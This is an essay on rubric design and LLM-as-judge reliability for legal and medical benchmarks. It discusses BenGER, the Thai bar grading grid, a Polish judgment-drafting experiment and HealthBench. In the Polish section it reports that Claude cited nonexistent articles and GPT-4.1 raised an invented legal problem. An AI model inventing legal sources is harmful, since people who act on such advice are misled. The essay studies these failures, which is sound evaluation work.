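Reasoning can also influence how a grader judges the result. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak graders overrated wrong answers simply because they came with fluent reasoning. Strong graders were more selective, but misleading reasoning that looked good still fooled them. BenGER's grader is less prone to this error because it is given the correct decision, but that also makes it more likely to mark down the reasoning just because the decision is wrong.

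### Would separate calls help?

One remedy is to ask for each score in a separate call, so that the model judging the application never sees the score for the result. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading framework (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), does this by default for that reason. Its test set of 100 chatbot conversations includes some that deliberately combine opposite qualities, such as a factual error in natural prose. A grader that relies on one overall impression should do badly on these. With separate calls, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label for factual accuracy in 87% of the conversations, and its kappa for naturalness was .72. It evidently didn't give every criterion the same verdict, but without a matching single-call run, we can't tell how much the separation contributed.

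In Sunkavalli's test of six inexpensive models, scoring each competency in its own call cut the median halo figure from .31 to .16, with a reduction in five of the six. The test was exploratory and added after the planned study, and less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate grades.

The evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three language models over 5,003 pairs of answers and criteria, once with the whole rubric and once with a single criterion per call. The individual figures changed, but the main conclusions did not. The study was designed to test whether cheaper classifiers can replace language models as graders, not to detect halo. Nagl also reports that GPT-5's grades on four American law finals were no closer to the professor's when it scored each element of the professor's rubric than when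 it gave one grade based on the same rubric. Scores for each element can come from a single call, so this finding isn't direct evidence against separate calls.

Grading the result and the application in separate calls is not enough if each call contains the full answer and the full reference solution, because the model can still detect that the decision is wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses two sets of instructions for multiple-choice questions. One tells the grader to give a 1 or a 0 for the chosen option and disregard the explanation. The other tells it to score from 0 to 5 how well the solver reasons, not just whether the answer is right. The grader still receives the full response when it scores the reasoning. Deleting the last line would hide the decision better, although a grader can usually infer the conclusion from the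 rest of a legal argument.

Telling the model to ignore what it has seen may not be enough. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested how scores from an earlier evaluation affect a new one, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the case where the study tried them. The comparison is only suggestive, because those scores were given to the model, whereas BenGER's grader first writes its own score for the result. Still, the finding favours keeping the information out of the prompt over asking the model to disregard it.

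### The case for crediting only reasoning

Nagl argues that a rubric should not give points for bare results, because doing so rewards guessing and penalises defensible alternatives. Points should instead go to stating the requirement, applying it to the facts and weighing the arguments.

Guessing is the simpler of the two problems. A rubric can make the result points conditional on some reasoning, as a crossed grid does by fixing a score for each combination of result and reasoning. This keeps the result points but stops rewarding pure guesses. Without such a condition, guessing matters most in an exam with only a few questions, because nobody can distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge by looking at the decision on a single question. Over BenGER's 531 questions, luck largely evens out. Pure guessing would give an accuracy between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases, far below even the weakest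 system.

Disputed questions are harder to score. If it is open whether Anna's choice of grey counts as a specification, BenGER's grader can award the result points for a well-argued "no". But to decide whether "no" is defensible, the grader has to assess the student's argument, which it also does for the application score. The student then earns points twice for a good argument if the grader recognises it, and loses heavily if it doesn't. Either way, the 40 result points add little information to the points for reasoning.

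German examination law allows either design. As Nagl explains, a defensible result can still get a low mark if the student argues for it poorly.

Scoring only the outcome also hides differences in quality. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark where models have to find associations between things, compared scoring the outcome with scoring the steps on 100 lines of reasoning. Answers that reached the right outcome in different ways often got similar outcome scores. In one example, two models both got 4 for their final answers but 1.3 and 1.8 for their steps. The study treats the higher step score as a sign of better reasoning, but finer scores are only an improvement if experts would draw the same distinctions.

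However, a scheme with no points for the result would give the second student full marks in the settled version of Anna's case, even though the answer contradicts its own reasoning by telling her to keep a sofa she is allowed to return. The 222 wrong decisions with a sound application show that AI systems do make such mistakes. An examiner can address this by giving a few points for a conclusion that follows from the argument. Either answer to a disputed question can still earn those points if the student's reasons support it.

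### The case for a heavy result share

Many questions do have one right answer, and a rubric that gives the result only a small share of the score can rank answers to them absurdly. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. When all criteria count equally, a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats the plain answer "Paris". Legal reasoning is not a trivial extra like these, but in Anna's case, too, enough points for other qualities outweighed the wrong decision.

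How much the right result should count also depends on how people will use the answer. If a chatbot wrongly tells Anna on 9 March that she may not return the sofa, she may rely on that conclusion and let the 14 days run out, however well the chatbot explains section 12. Giving that answer 60 points would be misleading in a benchmark meant to show whether people can safely act on legal advice.

However, a person who acts on advice often needs the reasons as well. The seller has already refused, so Anna has to explain why her choice of colour is not a specification. Wrong reasoning that leads to the right decision here may also lead to the wrong one in the next case, when a buyer asks for a fabric the seller doesn't stock. An examiner wants to know how the student will handle new cases, and the reasoning is better evidence of that than one correct decision.

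Reliability is another reason to give the result more weight. A program can compare a yes/no decision with a settled answer without error, while the score for application depends on the judgment of a grader that fluent prose may sway. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* adds that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right is also unlikely to judge the reasoning behind it reliably.

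This advantage shrinks in full cases, where the result is not a single word and "defensibly equivalent" solutions count. The result scores of BenGER's grader correlated with the human reviewers' average at .76 on case solutions written by people and at .62 on those written by AI systems. At that level of agreement, the result score is itself a judgment, and giving it a large share of the points would magnify its errors. A large share therefore works best for short, settled questions, which is another reason the drop from 40 to 20 points in BenGER's full cases is reasonable.

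How much the result's weight affects a ranking depends on how far apart the systems are. Llama 4 made more right decisions on the short questions than DeepSeek V4 Pro, 77% against 73%, but had a lower average score, 70.1 against 73.5. If result points followed the answer key exactly and the totals were plain sums, Llama 4 earned about 66% of the points not given for the result, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 74%. On those assumptions, DeepSeek would stay ahead until the result carried about two thirds of the score. Nagl and colleagues report decision accuracy next to the average score, so readers who care mainly about right conclusions can use that column instead of a score that gives the result 40 points.

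## What should a right result earn when the decisive rule is missing?

Suppose again that the courts have settled Anna's question in her favour. A third student writes that section 12 gives online buyers 14 days, that Anna gave notice after eight, and that she may therefore return the sofa. All of this is correct, but the student never mentions the exception for goods made to the buyer's specifications, which is the only reason to doubt the result.

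A scheme that adds up points gives this answer full marks for the result and less than full marks for norms and application. Thai bar examiners use a grid instead, and they can disagree sharply about answers with this kind of gap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same answers under the official rules.

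### A grid instead of a sum

Aspiring judges in Thailand must pass the bar examination. They write essays on legal cases, which examiners mark from 0 to 10, and they need about half the marks to pass. Since 2014, examiners have used a regulation with eight tiers, each based on both the result and the reasoning.

| Reasoning | Result matches the reference answer | Result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
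| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | no tier |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | no tier |

In the grid, the value of a right result depends on the reasoning, whereas in a plain sum it is worth the same number of points in every answer. Measured at the middle of each range, a right result adds half a point if the reasoning is unusable, 2 points if it is somewhat acceptable and 4.5 if it is good. A lucky guess with unusable reasoning earns at most 1 point.

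The grid also scores a wrong result with good reasoning (2 to 4) above a right result with unusable reasoning (0 to 1). The bare "yes" to Anna's question would therefore score below the well-reasoned wrong answer, though both would fail.

The 2015 rules for the entrance exams of Thai prosecutors and judges contain the same eight tiers. In *Technique for Writing Answer to Legal Exam*, the assistant prosecutor Saksaeng (ศักดิ์แสง, 2017) describes a common problem in which candidates reach the right result but get no marks. The tier for unusable reasoning explains why. Saksaeng advises candidates to get the law and the reasons right and not to worry about the result, which will usually follow.

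The drawback of this design is that much of the score depends on the one word a grader chooses to rate the reasoning. If the result is right, changing that word from "unusable" to "good" adds at least six of the ten points, and the regulation defines neither word. By comparison, under BenGER's scheme for short questions, an answer that gets no credit for norms loses 25 of 100 points.

### Three examiners, 26 models and 15 answers

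In early 2026, 42 people preparing for the Thai bar and eight language models answered three questions on partnership and company law. Three examiners, A, B and C, each marked all 50 answers to one question without knowing that some came from models. For five participants, the other two examiners also marked each answer without seeing the first mark, so 15 answers have marks from all three.

The 26 models then graded the same 15 answers. Every grader, human or model, worked from the question, the regulation, the reference answer and the candidate's answer. The models returned a tier, a score within that tier's range and a paragraph of reasons.

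The examiners had written the questions and reference answers before the exam, but they did not practise marking together before grading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues left out this practice on purpose, because it would have removed the differences they wanted to measure and because benchmarks often rely on a single expert who has had none.

### The refrigerator case

The examiners disagreed about one question. Jipatha Electricals replaces its directors and registers the change on 28 February 2012. On 1 March, before the official gazette has published the change, two of the old directors buy 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. Part (a) asks whether the seller can demand the price from the company. In part (b), which is independent of (a), two of the new directors order refrigerators from another seller, and the company refuses delivery because the gazette has not yet published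 their appointment. Each part is worth 5 points, and the company is liable in both.

According to the reference answer, Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code generally lets a company rely on a registered change of directors. By itself, that rule would allow Jipatha to refuse payment in part (a). But under Section 1023/1, the company can't use this defence against someone who acted in good faith. The seller had no reason to know about the change, so the company has to pay. A candidate who leaves out Section 1023/1 has therefore missed the rule that produces the result, which is a worse omission than in Anna's case, where the missing exception does not apply.

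Three candidates reached the right result but, according to the study, did not name Section 1023/1. One of them (answer 1 in the table) argued that third parties could not be expected to know of an unpublished change, that buying refrigerators was within the company's purpose under Section 66, and that the law therefore protected the seller.

| Answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
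|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

Examiner A treated the omission in answer 1 as decisive and gave minimal credit. Examiner B wrote that the answer implied the exception without naming it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate, because the regulation has no rule on whether a missing decisive section makes the reasoning unusable or merely imperfect.

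That explanation fits answer 1 better than answer 2, where A raised a different objection. A wrote that the candidate had not dealt with the difference between registering a change and publishing it, and had reached the right result by a wrong route. But GPT-5.4 Pro credited the same answer with citing that difference, and Claude credited it with using Section 1023/1, which Gemini found missing. A clearer regulation would not settle this disagreement, because the graders differed about what the candidate had written.

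A and Claude both describe Answer 1 as relying on Section 1023, but the only section it cites by number in the published translation is 66. They presumably recognised the rule from its content. If stating the content of the rule is enough for Section 1023, it is not obvious why an answer should have to cite Section 1023/1 by number.

The regulation also requires graders to score each issue separately when a question raises several, which should have narrowed the dispute. The missing section affects only part (a), where the strict reading would give 0 to 0.5 of the 5 points. If the reasoning in part (b) is good, that part earns 3.5 to 4. The total is then 3.5 to 4.5, compared with 7 to 8 if the reasoning in both parts is good. The two readings would differ by about 3.5 points, instead of the 6 or 7 between A and the others on answer 1. A's comment on that answer mentions no fault in part (b),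 so the omission alone does not explain a mark of 1. The models' prompt also included the rule, but it called for one tier and one score for the whole answer.

### Which reading did the models adopt?

Akarajaradwong and colleagues sorted the models by the average score each gave the three disputed answers. They counted 22 of the 26 models as in or near the range of 6 to 8 that B and C used. Sixteen of these averaged within that range, four between 5.17 and 5.83, and two above 8. Three more averaged between 4.5 and 4.83. No model scored all three answers within A's range of 1 to 2.

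GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 5.5. It justified its low scores much as A did, by pointing to the missing section. So a model can apply the strict reading, but none of the 26 did so consistently.

The 22 models also graded differently from one another. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the three answers 7.5 to 8 because the result was right, while noting that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. The three models in the table above, which the study examined most closely, mostly chose "acceptable", a tier between the two human readings. An average in the middle need not reflect a considered position. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.83 because it gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5.

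Graders can also disagree about an answer even when they give it the same score. Examiner B gave one answer to the partnership question 4 points for a wrong result with good reasoning. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer 4 points for a right result with weak reasoning. A benchmark that uses such a grid should therefore store the tier along with the score.

### Five disputed answers or three?

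The study's abstract refers to five disputed answers, which are all the answers to the refrigerator question, but its main text identifies three. Only those three, shown in the table, have scores split between 1–2 and 6–8. On the other two, the examiners' scores differed by at most three points.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much graders differ on the same answer with how much any two scores in the set differ:

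α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The scale reads like that of kappa, and a negative value means that graders differ more on the same answer than chance would predict.

| Answers | Number | Three examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership and shareholder questions | 10 | .75 | .75 |
| Refrigerator question | 5 | −.34 | .68 |
| All except the three disputed answers | 12 | .73 | .79 |
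| All | 15 | .36 | .77 |

The figure of −.34 is for the five answers, not the three. But those three answers account for 72% of the examiners' disagreement across all 15, measured by the variance of the marks for each answer. Without them, the examiners agree with each other almost as well as the three models do.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues go further and call agreement on the 12 undisputed answers universal among the 29 graders. Their figures don't support that. The models' average scores on those answers range from 4.71 to 7.41, a gap large enough to decide whether a typical candidate passes.

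### What the average examiner hides

Developers often choose a model grader by comparing its scores with the average of several experts' scores. On the three disputed answers, the examiners' averages are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. No examiner gave any of these answers a mark between 2 and 6, so none of them gave a mark equal to the average. Yet the grader that matches these averages does best in the comparison.

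| Grader | Average distance from the examiners' average |
|---|---|
| Gives every disputed answer a 5 | 0.2 |
| Grades like B | 1.6 |
| Grades like C | 2.1 |
| Grades like A | 3.7 |

A developer who picks the model that best matches the examiners' grades will reject one that grades like examiner A, even if A's reading is legitimate. Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn of this, and it applies to any panel that splits two to one. This selection effect doesn't explain why the 26 models leaned towards B and C, because nobody had selected them for their agreement with the examiners, and the study doesn't establish the cause.

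Alpha among the models measures only how much they agree with one another, so a high value does not reveal the problem. Developers can see the split by reporting agreement for each question and comparing the model with each examiner separately.

The choice already affects a public leaderboard. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranks 33 AI systems on Thai court cases with the same grid, using the median score of Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. On the three disputed exam answers, that median would be 5.5, 7 and 5.5, so all three would pass. If many systems leave out decisive sections, grading by A could produce quite a different leaderboard.

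*NitiBench+* reduces the problem in two ways. It scores each sub-question separately, and it gives a second score for how well the sections an answer cites match those the court relied on. Answer 1 would get zero on that second score for part (a), because Section 66 is not among the sections in the reference answer. The second score shows the omission but not how many marks the answer should lose for it.

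### How much can three answers prove?

The evidence for a split between two readings comes from three examiners' answers to one question, and only one of them, A, read the regulation strictly. If the three were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of Thai examiners who read it strictly would run from about 1% to 91%. A's reading may be a personal quirk or the majority view. The study therefore shows that the models lean towards two of the three examiners, but it can't show that they follow the majority of the profession.

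A also tends to use more of the scale. On the 12 undisputed answers, A's marks have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 1.6 each for B and C. Some of the gap on the disputed answers may come from this habit rather than from a view about missing sections.

Adding models does not solve the problem, because all 26 graded the same three answers with the same prompt. Many are also close relatives, including five versions of Qwen and four of Claude. Their scores are good evidence that models from many companies are lenient about this omission, but weak evidence about other omissions, exams or prompts.

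The alpha values are imprecise too. The 95% interval runs from −.09 to .71 for the examiners and from .54 to .91 for the three models. Akarajaradwong and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and expect the exact values to change in a replication. They also conclude, more modestly, that experts can agree well on most answers and still split where the rules leave a gap. That is plausible and doesn't depend on the exact values. The claim that models systematically miss minority readings needs more questions and examiners to support it.

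### Closing the gap

One added sentence could tell graders what to do about a missing decisive rule. Its wording depends on the reading that the examiners want.

- **Strict, as A graded:** "If the reasons on an issue do not name the provision that decides it, the grader shall treat them as unusable, even if the result is correct."
- **Lenient, as B and C graded:** "If the reasons on an issue convey the content of the deciding provision without naming it, the grader shall treat them as good and may reflect the missing name only by choosing 7 instead of 8."
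- **In between, as the three models mostly graded:** "If the reasons on an issue convey the content of the deciding provision without naming it, the grader shall treat them as acceptable instead of good."

The strict sentence is the easiest to apply, since a program could search each answer for "1023/1". But it would fail a candidate who explains the good-faith exception perfectly and forgets its number, and it would accept the number from one who doesn't understand it.

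The other two sentences require a judgment about content, and answer 1 shows how hard that can be. It explains that the seller could not have known of the change and concludes that the law protects the seller, but it never states that a company can't use its directors' lack of authority against a buyer or seller in good faith. B, who wrote the reference answer, thought the answer implied this exception, while A thought the candidate had not expressed it. So the reference answer for each question would have to specify what counts as conveying the rule. For part (a), that could be a yes/no criterion: "The answer explains that the company cannot rely on the change of directors against a seller who did not know of it."

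In published advice, ศักดิ์แสง tells candidates that they must state the legal rule but need not give its section number. A wrong number may cost marks, and a correct one may earn slightly more than the same answer without it. This is one prosecutor's guidance and does not bind examiners, but candidates who followed it would have good reason to object to the strict sentence. They would have less reason to object to a low mark for part (a) if their answer contained neither the number nor the rule.

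## When should one serious error cap or fail the whole answer?

A plain sum of points is compensatory, meaning that any strength can offset any weakness. In a non-compensatory scheme, one failure decides the result, as in a driving test, where a learner who runs a red light fails however well they park. The Thai grid lies between the two because it caps a candidate with the wrong result at 4 of 10 marks, even for good reasoning.

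### Three ways to write the rule

Let S be the sum of an answer's points and P the pass mark. If the answer contains a serious error, a scheme can respond in three ways:

- **Cap:** total = min(S, C), where C is the highest total the scheme still allows.
- **Pass/fail condition:** total = S, but the answer fails even if S ≥ P.
- **Deduction:** total = max(0, S − D), where D is the penalty.

A fourth student writes a well-organised solution to Anna's case, but cites a nonexistent section 40 of the Act as excluding furniture from all returns, and so concludes that Anna must keep the sofa. Under BenGER's scheme for full cases, a grader might still award 20 of 35 points for issues and law, 30 of 35 for application, depth and method, and 10 of 10 for form. Even with no points for the result, the student would score 60 and pass comfortably.

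The table shows how a cap of 40, a condition and a deduction of 15 affect this answer, as well as a stronger and a weaker answer with the same error. The pass mark is 50.

| Points before the rule | Cap of 40 | Pass/fail condition | Deduction of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 40, fail | 75, fail | 60, pass |
| 60 | 40, fail | 60, fail | 45, fail |
| 30 | 30, fail | 30, fail | 15, fail |

The cap removes the difference between the two better answers and doesn't lower the weak one's score. The condition keeps the points, so students can still see how good the rest of their work was, but it doesn't affect a leaderboard that averages points. With a deduction, which medical and professional rubrics often write as negative points, points earned elsewhere can still partly make up for the error, and the strongest student passes. To fail every possible answer on a 100-point scale, the penalty would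 have to exceed 50.

Examiners also combine these rules. Under Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Probeklausur*, the marking notes for a mock law exam, students can pass only if they choose a comprehensible approach and master the German four-step style. This pass/fail condition applies to the method rather than the result. The notes also cap part of the score, since a section without correct citations can't earn full points. The wording leaves each marker to decide whether to deduct one point or five for a wrong citation.

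### Three failed judgments with 85 to 90 points

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which three AI models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and a model did the grading. The Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part of the exam, candidates have two hours to draft a judgment. To pass, they need at least 50 of 100 points and must not make any "cardinal errors".

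In the exam case, a public buyer rejected a bid because one of the bidder's documents was incomplete. The correct solution was that the bidder's appeal succeeds, because the buyer should first have asked for the missing material under Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law.

The official committee and GPT-4o graded the three judgments separately. GPT-4o used eight criteria from the committee's documents and a key listing twelve points of the correct legal analysis. Each cell below gives the committee's score, then GPT-4o's.

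| Part | Maximum | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 20 | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions | 30 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic or wording of the ruling | 10 | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language | 10 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total | 100 | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

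The committee and the grader may have scored different things in the fourth row. The results describe it as the flow of logic, but the grader was prompted to assess the precision and enforceability of the ruling. This hardly affects the comparison, because for GPT-4.1's judgment, legal provisions and facts account for 50 points of the 51-point difference between the two totals.

The grader also barely distinguished the texts. The committee's highest and lowest scores were 29 points apart, while the grader's were five apart. The committee considered the judgment by Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, a rough outline. It was dated before the appeal it decided and misunderstood the central legal question. Claude's judgment reached a largely correct decision but cited nonexistent articles and contradicted itself. GPT-4.1's looked professional but relied on irrelevant rulings and, according to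 the committee, raised a problem that the case did not contain.

A cap for wrong results, like the one in BenGER's prompt for short questions, would therefore not have applied to Claude's judgment, whose fatal errors were in the law and the reasoning.

### What the rubric lacked and what the grader missed

The grader's prompt did not list cardinal errors or attach any consequence to them, and the twelve items in the key had no point values. But the missing rule on cardinal errors can't explain the grader's high scores, because all three judgments were below 50 on the committee's points alone and would have failed without such a rule.

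The larger problem in the grader's published comments is that most of the errors below contradict the answer key or fall under a criterion stated in the prompt.

| Error the committee found | What the prompt contained | What the grader wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik misread the central issue and the ban on adding documents in Article 107(3) | The key names Article 107(2) as the decisive rule | A "minor discrepancy"; 28 of 30 points for legal provisions |
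| All three judgments allocated the costs wrongly | The key gives the amount and who pays it | Nothing |
| GPT-4.1 named a panel of several members | The key explains why one member was enough | Nothing |
| Claude cited articles that do not exist | A criterion on choosing the correct provisions, but no text of the statute | Provisions "correctly referenced" |
| Claude left out the signatures, date and place | A criterion on mandatory components | Most components present; 18 of 20 points |

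A rule that fails an answer for a cardinal error works only if the grader notices the error. In the first of the five rows, the grader found the right spot but treated a fundamental mistake as a small one. A list that named this mistake as cardinal might have changed that score. In the other four rows, the grader would first have had to look for the mistake. Nagl points out that nobody has tested whether such a rule would have caught these failures.

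The study's title is broader than its evidence, which consists of three texts and one grader, GPT-4o, that is now old. Karp and colleagues had planned a blind comparison, but exam secrecy prevented it, so the committee knew that AI had written the judgments. That may have made the committee harsher, although its members denied this. The study also reports no GPT-4o scores for human candidates, so GPT-4o may give almost any tidy judgment 85 to 90 points. Still, a gap of 28 to 0 on the same criterion, three times in a row, is far larger than ordinary disagreement between examiners.

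### How low is "substantially limits"?

In BenGER's prompt for short questions, a wrong yes/no decision "substantially limits" the maximum score, even if parts of the reasoning are plausible, but the prompt gives no figure for the limit.

Even without this instruction, an answer with a wrong decision can earn at most 60 points. One grader could read the instruction as a reminder of that limit, while another could read it as an order to lower the score further. Suppose both give an answer 0 for the result, 23 for norms, 22 for application and 9 for clarity. The first reports 54, which is a pass, while the second may report 30, although they agree on the score for every part.

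Here is what caps of 50 and 30 would do to three answers with a wrong decision.

| Reasoning | Plain sum | Cap of 50 | Cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 60 | 50 | 30 |
| Good | 48 | 48 | 30 |
| Weak | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A cap of 50 changes very little. It affects only answers that earn more than 50 of the remaining 60 points, and these still pass because 50 is a pass. It also gives the excellent wrong answer the same score as a bare "yes" with full marks for clarity.

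With a cap of 30, every answer with a wrong decision fails and scores below an answer that gives only the right decision. But wrong answers with excellent reasoning then get the same total as those with good reasoning. That would hide much of the information in the 222 BenGER answers that combined a wrong decision with a sound application. Any cap below 50 also makes a right or defensible decision a condition for passing, which the prompt does not state.

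The published results suggest that the grader gave some answers 50 points or more even though their decisions differed from the key. Claude Opus 4.7 made the right decision in 81% of its answers and passed in 86%, so at least about 5% of its answers passed with a decision that differed from the key. The grader may have accepted some of these decisions as defensible and awarded result points, or it may have given the answers at least 50 of the 60 other points without capping their scores below 50. Nagl and colleagues do not publish a breakdown showing which happened.

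The ambiguity could easily be removed by having the model answer a separate yes/no question, "Is the decision wrong and also not defensible?" If the answer is yes, a program could then apply a stated cap to the sum. The prompt for full cases has no comparable instruction, so a solution with no points for the result can in theory reach 80 points, a grade of 13 out of 18.

### The case against a cap

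A cap makes a student lose more points when the grader makes a mistake. Suppose a student argues flawlessly, in the disputed version of Anna's case, that she must keep the sofa. A grader who recognises this as defensible can award 100 points. A grader who marks the decision as wrong can award 60 under a plain sum, 50 with the higher cap and 30 with the lower, so the student loses 40, 50 or 70 points.

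A small slip can lose just as many points. Another student explains section 12 perfectly but misreads 9 March as 19 March, finds that Anna gave notice too late and answers "no". The student might lose seven points for application and the 40 for the result, leaving 53. A cap of 30 takes away another 23 for the same misread date. It also goes against the principle that an examiner should not penalise a follow-on error again.

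False alarms are a further problem if fatal errors are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 answers contain a fatal error, and the grader detects 80% of these but also flags 4% of the sound answers. It flags 40 answers correctly and 38 wrongly, so almost half of the capped answers are sound. A false alarm on one criterion, which would take off a few points under a plain sum, can fail a good answer under a cap or a pass/fail condition.

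### Naming fatal errors in advance

Examiners disagree about which errors should be enough to fail a script. Nagl, drawing on Strecker and colleagues, therefore wants each point sheet to define these errors in advance and state the consequence, either minus points or a grade below the computed one. The examiner must still give a reason for each deduction, because it is a grading decision.

A disputed result shouldn't cap or fail an answer, because a sound argument can support it. Nor should a misread date in a student exam, where the rest of the answer still shows what the student knows. But a benchmark of legal advice may have good reason to cap an answer for a misread date, because customers act on such answers. An invented statute is a better reason to cap or fail an answer when the whole decision rests on it, since good structure can't make that answer usable.

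The entries should be specific enough for a grader to check one at a time. For the Polish exam, the list could have included whether every cited article exists, whether the judgment names a single-member panel, and whether it considers the buyer's duty to request the missing documents. A program can check article numbers against the statute, which would have exposed the ones Claude invented regardless of how GPT-4o graded them. The last check needs legal judgment, so the grader should quote the passage it relies on, or explain what is missing, and leave the decision to fail the script to an examiner.

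No list of serious errors will cover everything, and GPT-4.1's invented legal problem would have been hard to predict. An examiner may need to fail an answer for an error that nobody foresaw, and must then explain in writing why the error outweighs everything the answer got right and apply the same standard to every other script with that error. A benchmark with thousands of answers has no examiner to do this for each one, but its developers can check a sample of the flagged and unflagged answers by hand and publish the scores with and without the cap.

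## How do medicine, finance and mathematics divide the points?

Medical benchmarks routinely subtract points for errors, which legal exam schemes rarely do. Mathematicians rely less on subtracting points and instead give almost no credit for a right answer without an argument.

### Medicine: credit for safe advice, deductions for harm

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for them. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, and a model grader decides whether the answer meets it.

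One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain. An answer earns 9 points if it tells the user to call the emergency services and gives the right number, an instruction that a frightened patient can follow at once. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japan. None of 54 AI answers in Japanese met this criterion when the translated rubric still required Brazilian numbers, but 48 did when it required Japan's 119 instead. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but gave no number, so they earned none of the 9 points.

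The score for a conversation is

score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points.

Here is an invented rubric for a similar case, with the verdicts on one answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +9 | Yes |
| Advises against driving to the hospital | +6 | No |
| Says which symptoms to report | +5 | Yes |
| Says the pain will probably pass by itself | −8 | Yes |

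The answer scores (9 + 5 − 8) / (9 + 6 + 5), or 0.30. Without the false reassurance, it would score 0.70. An answer that offers only the reassurance scores −0.40, and HealthBench keeps that negative value. It limits only the average over all conversations to the range from 0 to 1, so one dangerous answer can cancel part of the credit for good ones. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out that every conversation counts equally in that average, however many criteria it has.

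Physicians sort the scheme's criteria into five groups, and neither the result nor the reasoning has a fixed share. In the Japanese version, 43% of the criteria concern completeness, 29% accuracy, 16% awareness of the user's context, 7% communication and 4% following instructions. The shares of the points may differ.

### What negative criteria can and can't catch

Negative criteria, which describe something an answer should avoid, are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria were negative.

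Point deductions are also easy to get wrong. Hisada and colleagues found a rubric that gave 7 points for advice to stop a medication and subtracted 10 for the same advice. An answer that recommended stopping would get −3 points, while one that ignored the question would get 0. Another criterion subtracted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a good answer should contain. More than a third of the problems that the physicians corrected came from the original rubrics and were unrelated to Japan.

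Even a well-written negative criterion catches only errors its author foresaw. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took AI answers to 500 HealthBench questions, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the two versions most often tied. With a tie counted as half a win, the original won 59.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from a rubric that detected none of the errors.

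The rubrics gave the original a higher score in a majority of pairs for only three of 13 types of error. Wrong doses were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians agreed that they matter. A rubric writer can include "recommends paracetamol" in advance, but can't list every wrong dose. The rubrics did worse in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor based on real clinicians' chats, with results hardly better than chance. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with about eleven in HealthBench.

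### Do the graders agree with physicians?

HealthBench includes 60,896 physician verdicts for testing graders. According to *Does the Citation Matter?*, these verdicts cover 34 criteria that many conversations share. But 85% of the criteria in its own test were each written for a single conversation, so the verdicts don't test graders on the most common kind of criterion.

Hisada and colleagues did check such criteria. Their best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, reached a kappa of .70 with the physicians' final verdicts on 997 criteria, while two physicians judging independently reached .51. The comparison favors the model because the final verdicts came after a review that settled the physicians' disagreements. It still suggests that a current model can apply a medical rubric about as consistently as a physician, although that doesn't help if the rubric omits the error.

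### Finance and law: advice that somebody can act on

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) applied HealthBench's method to finance and law. Its 182 professionals wrote 600 finance and 500 legal questions with 19,356 criteria, each worth −10 to 10 points, as in HealthBench.

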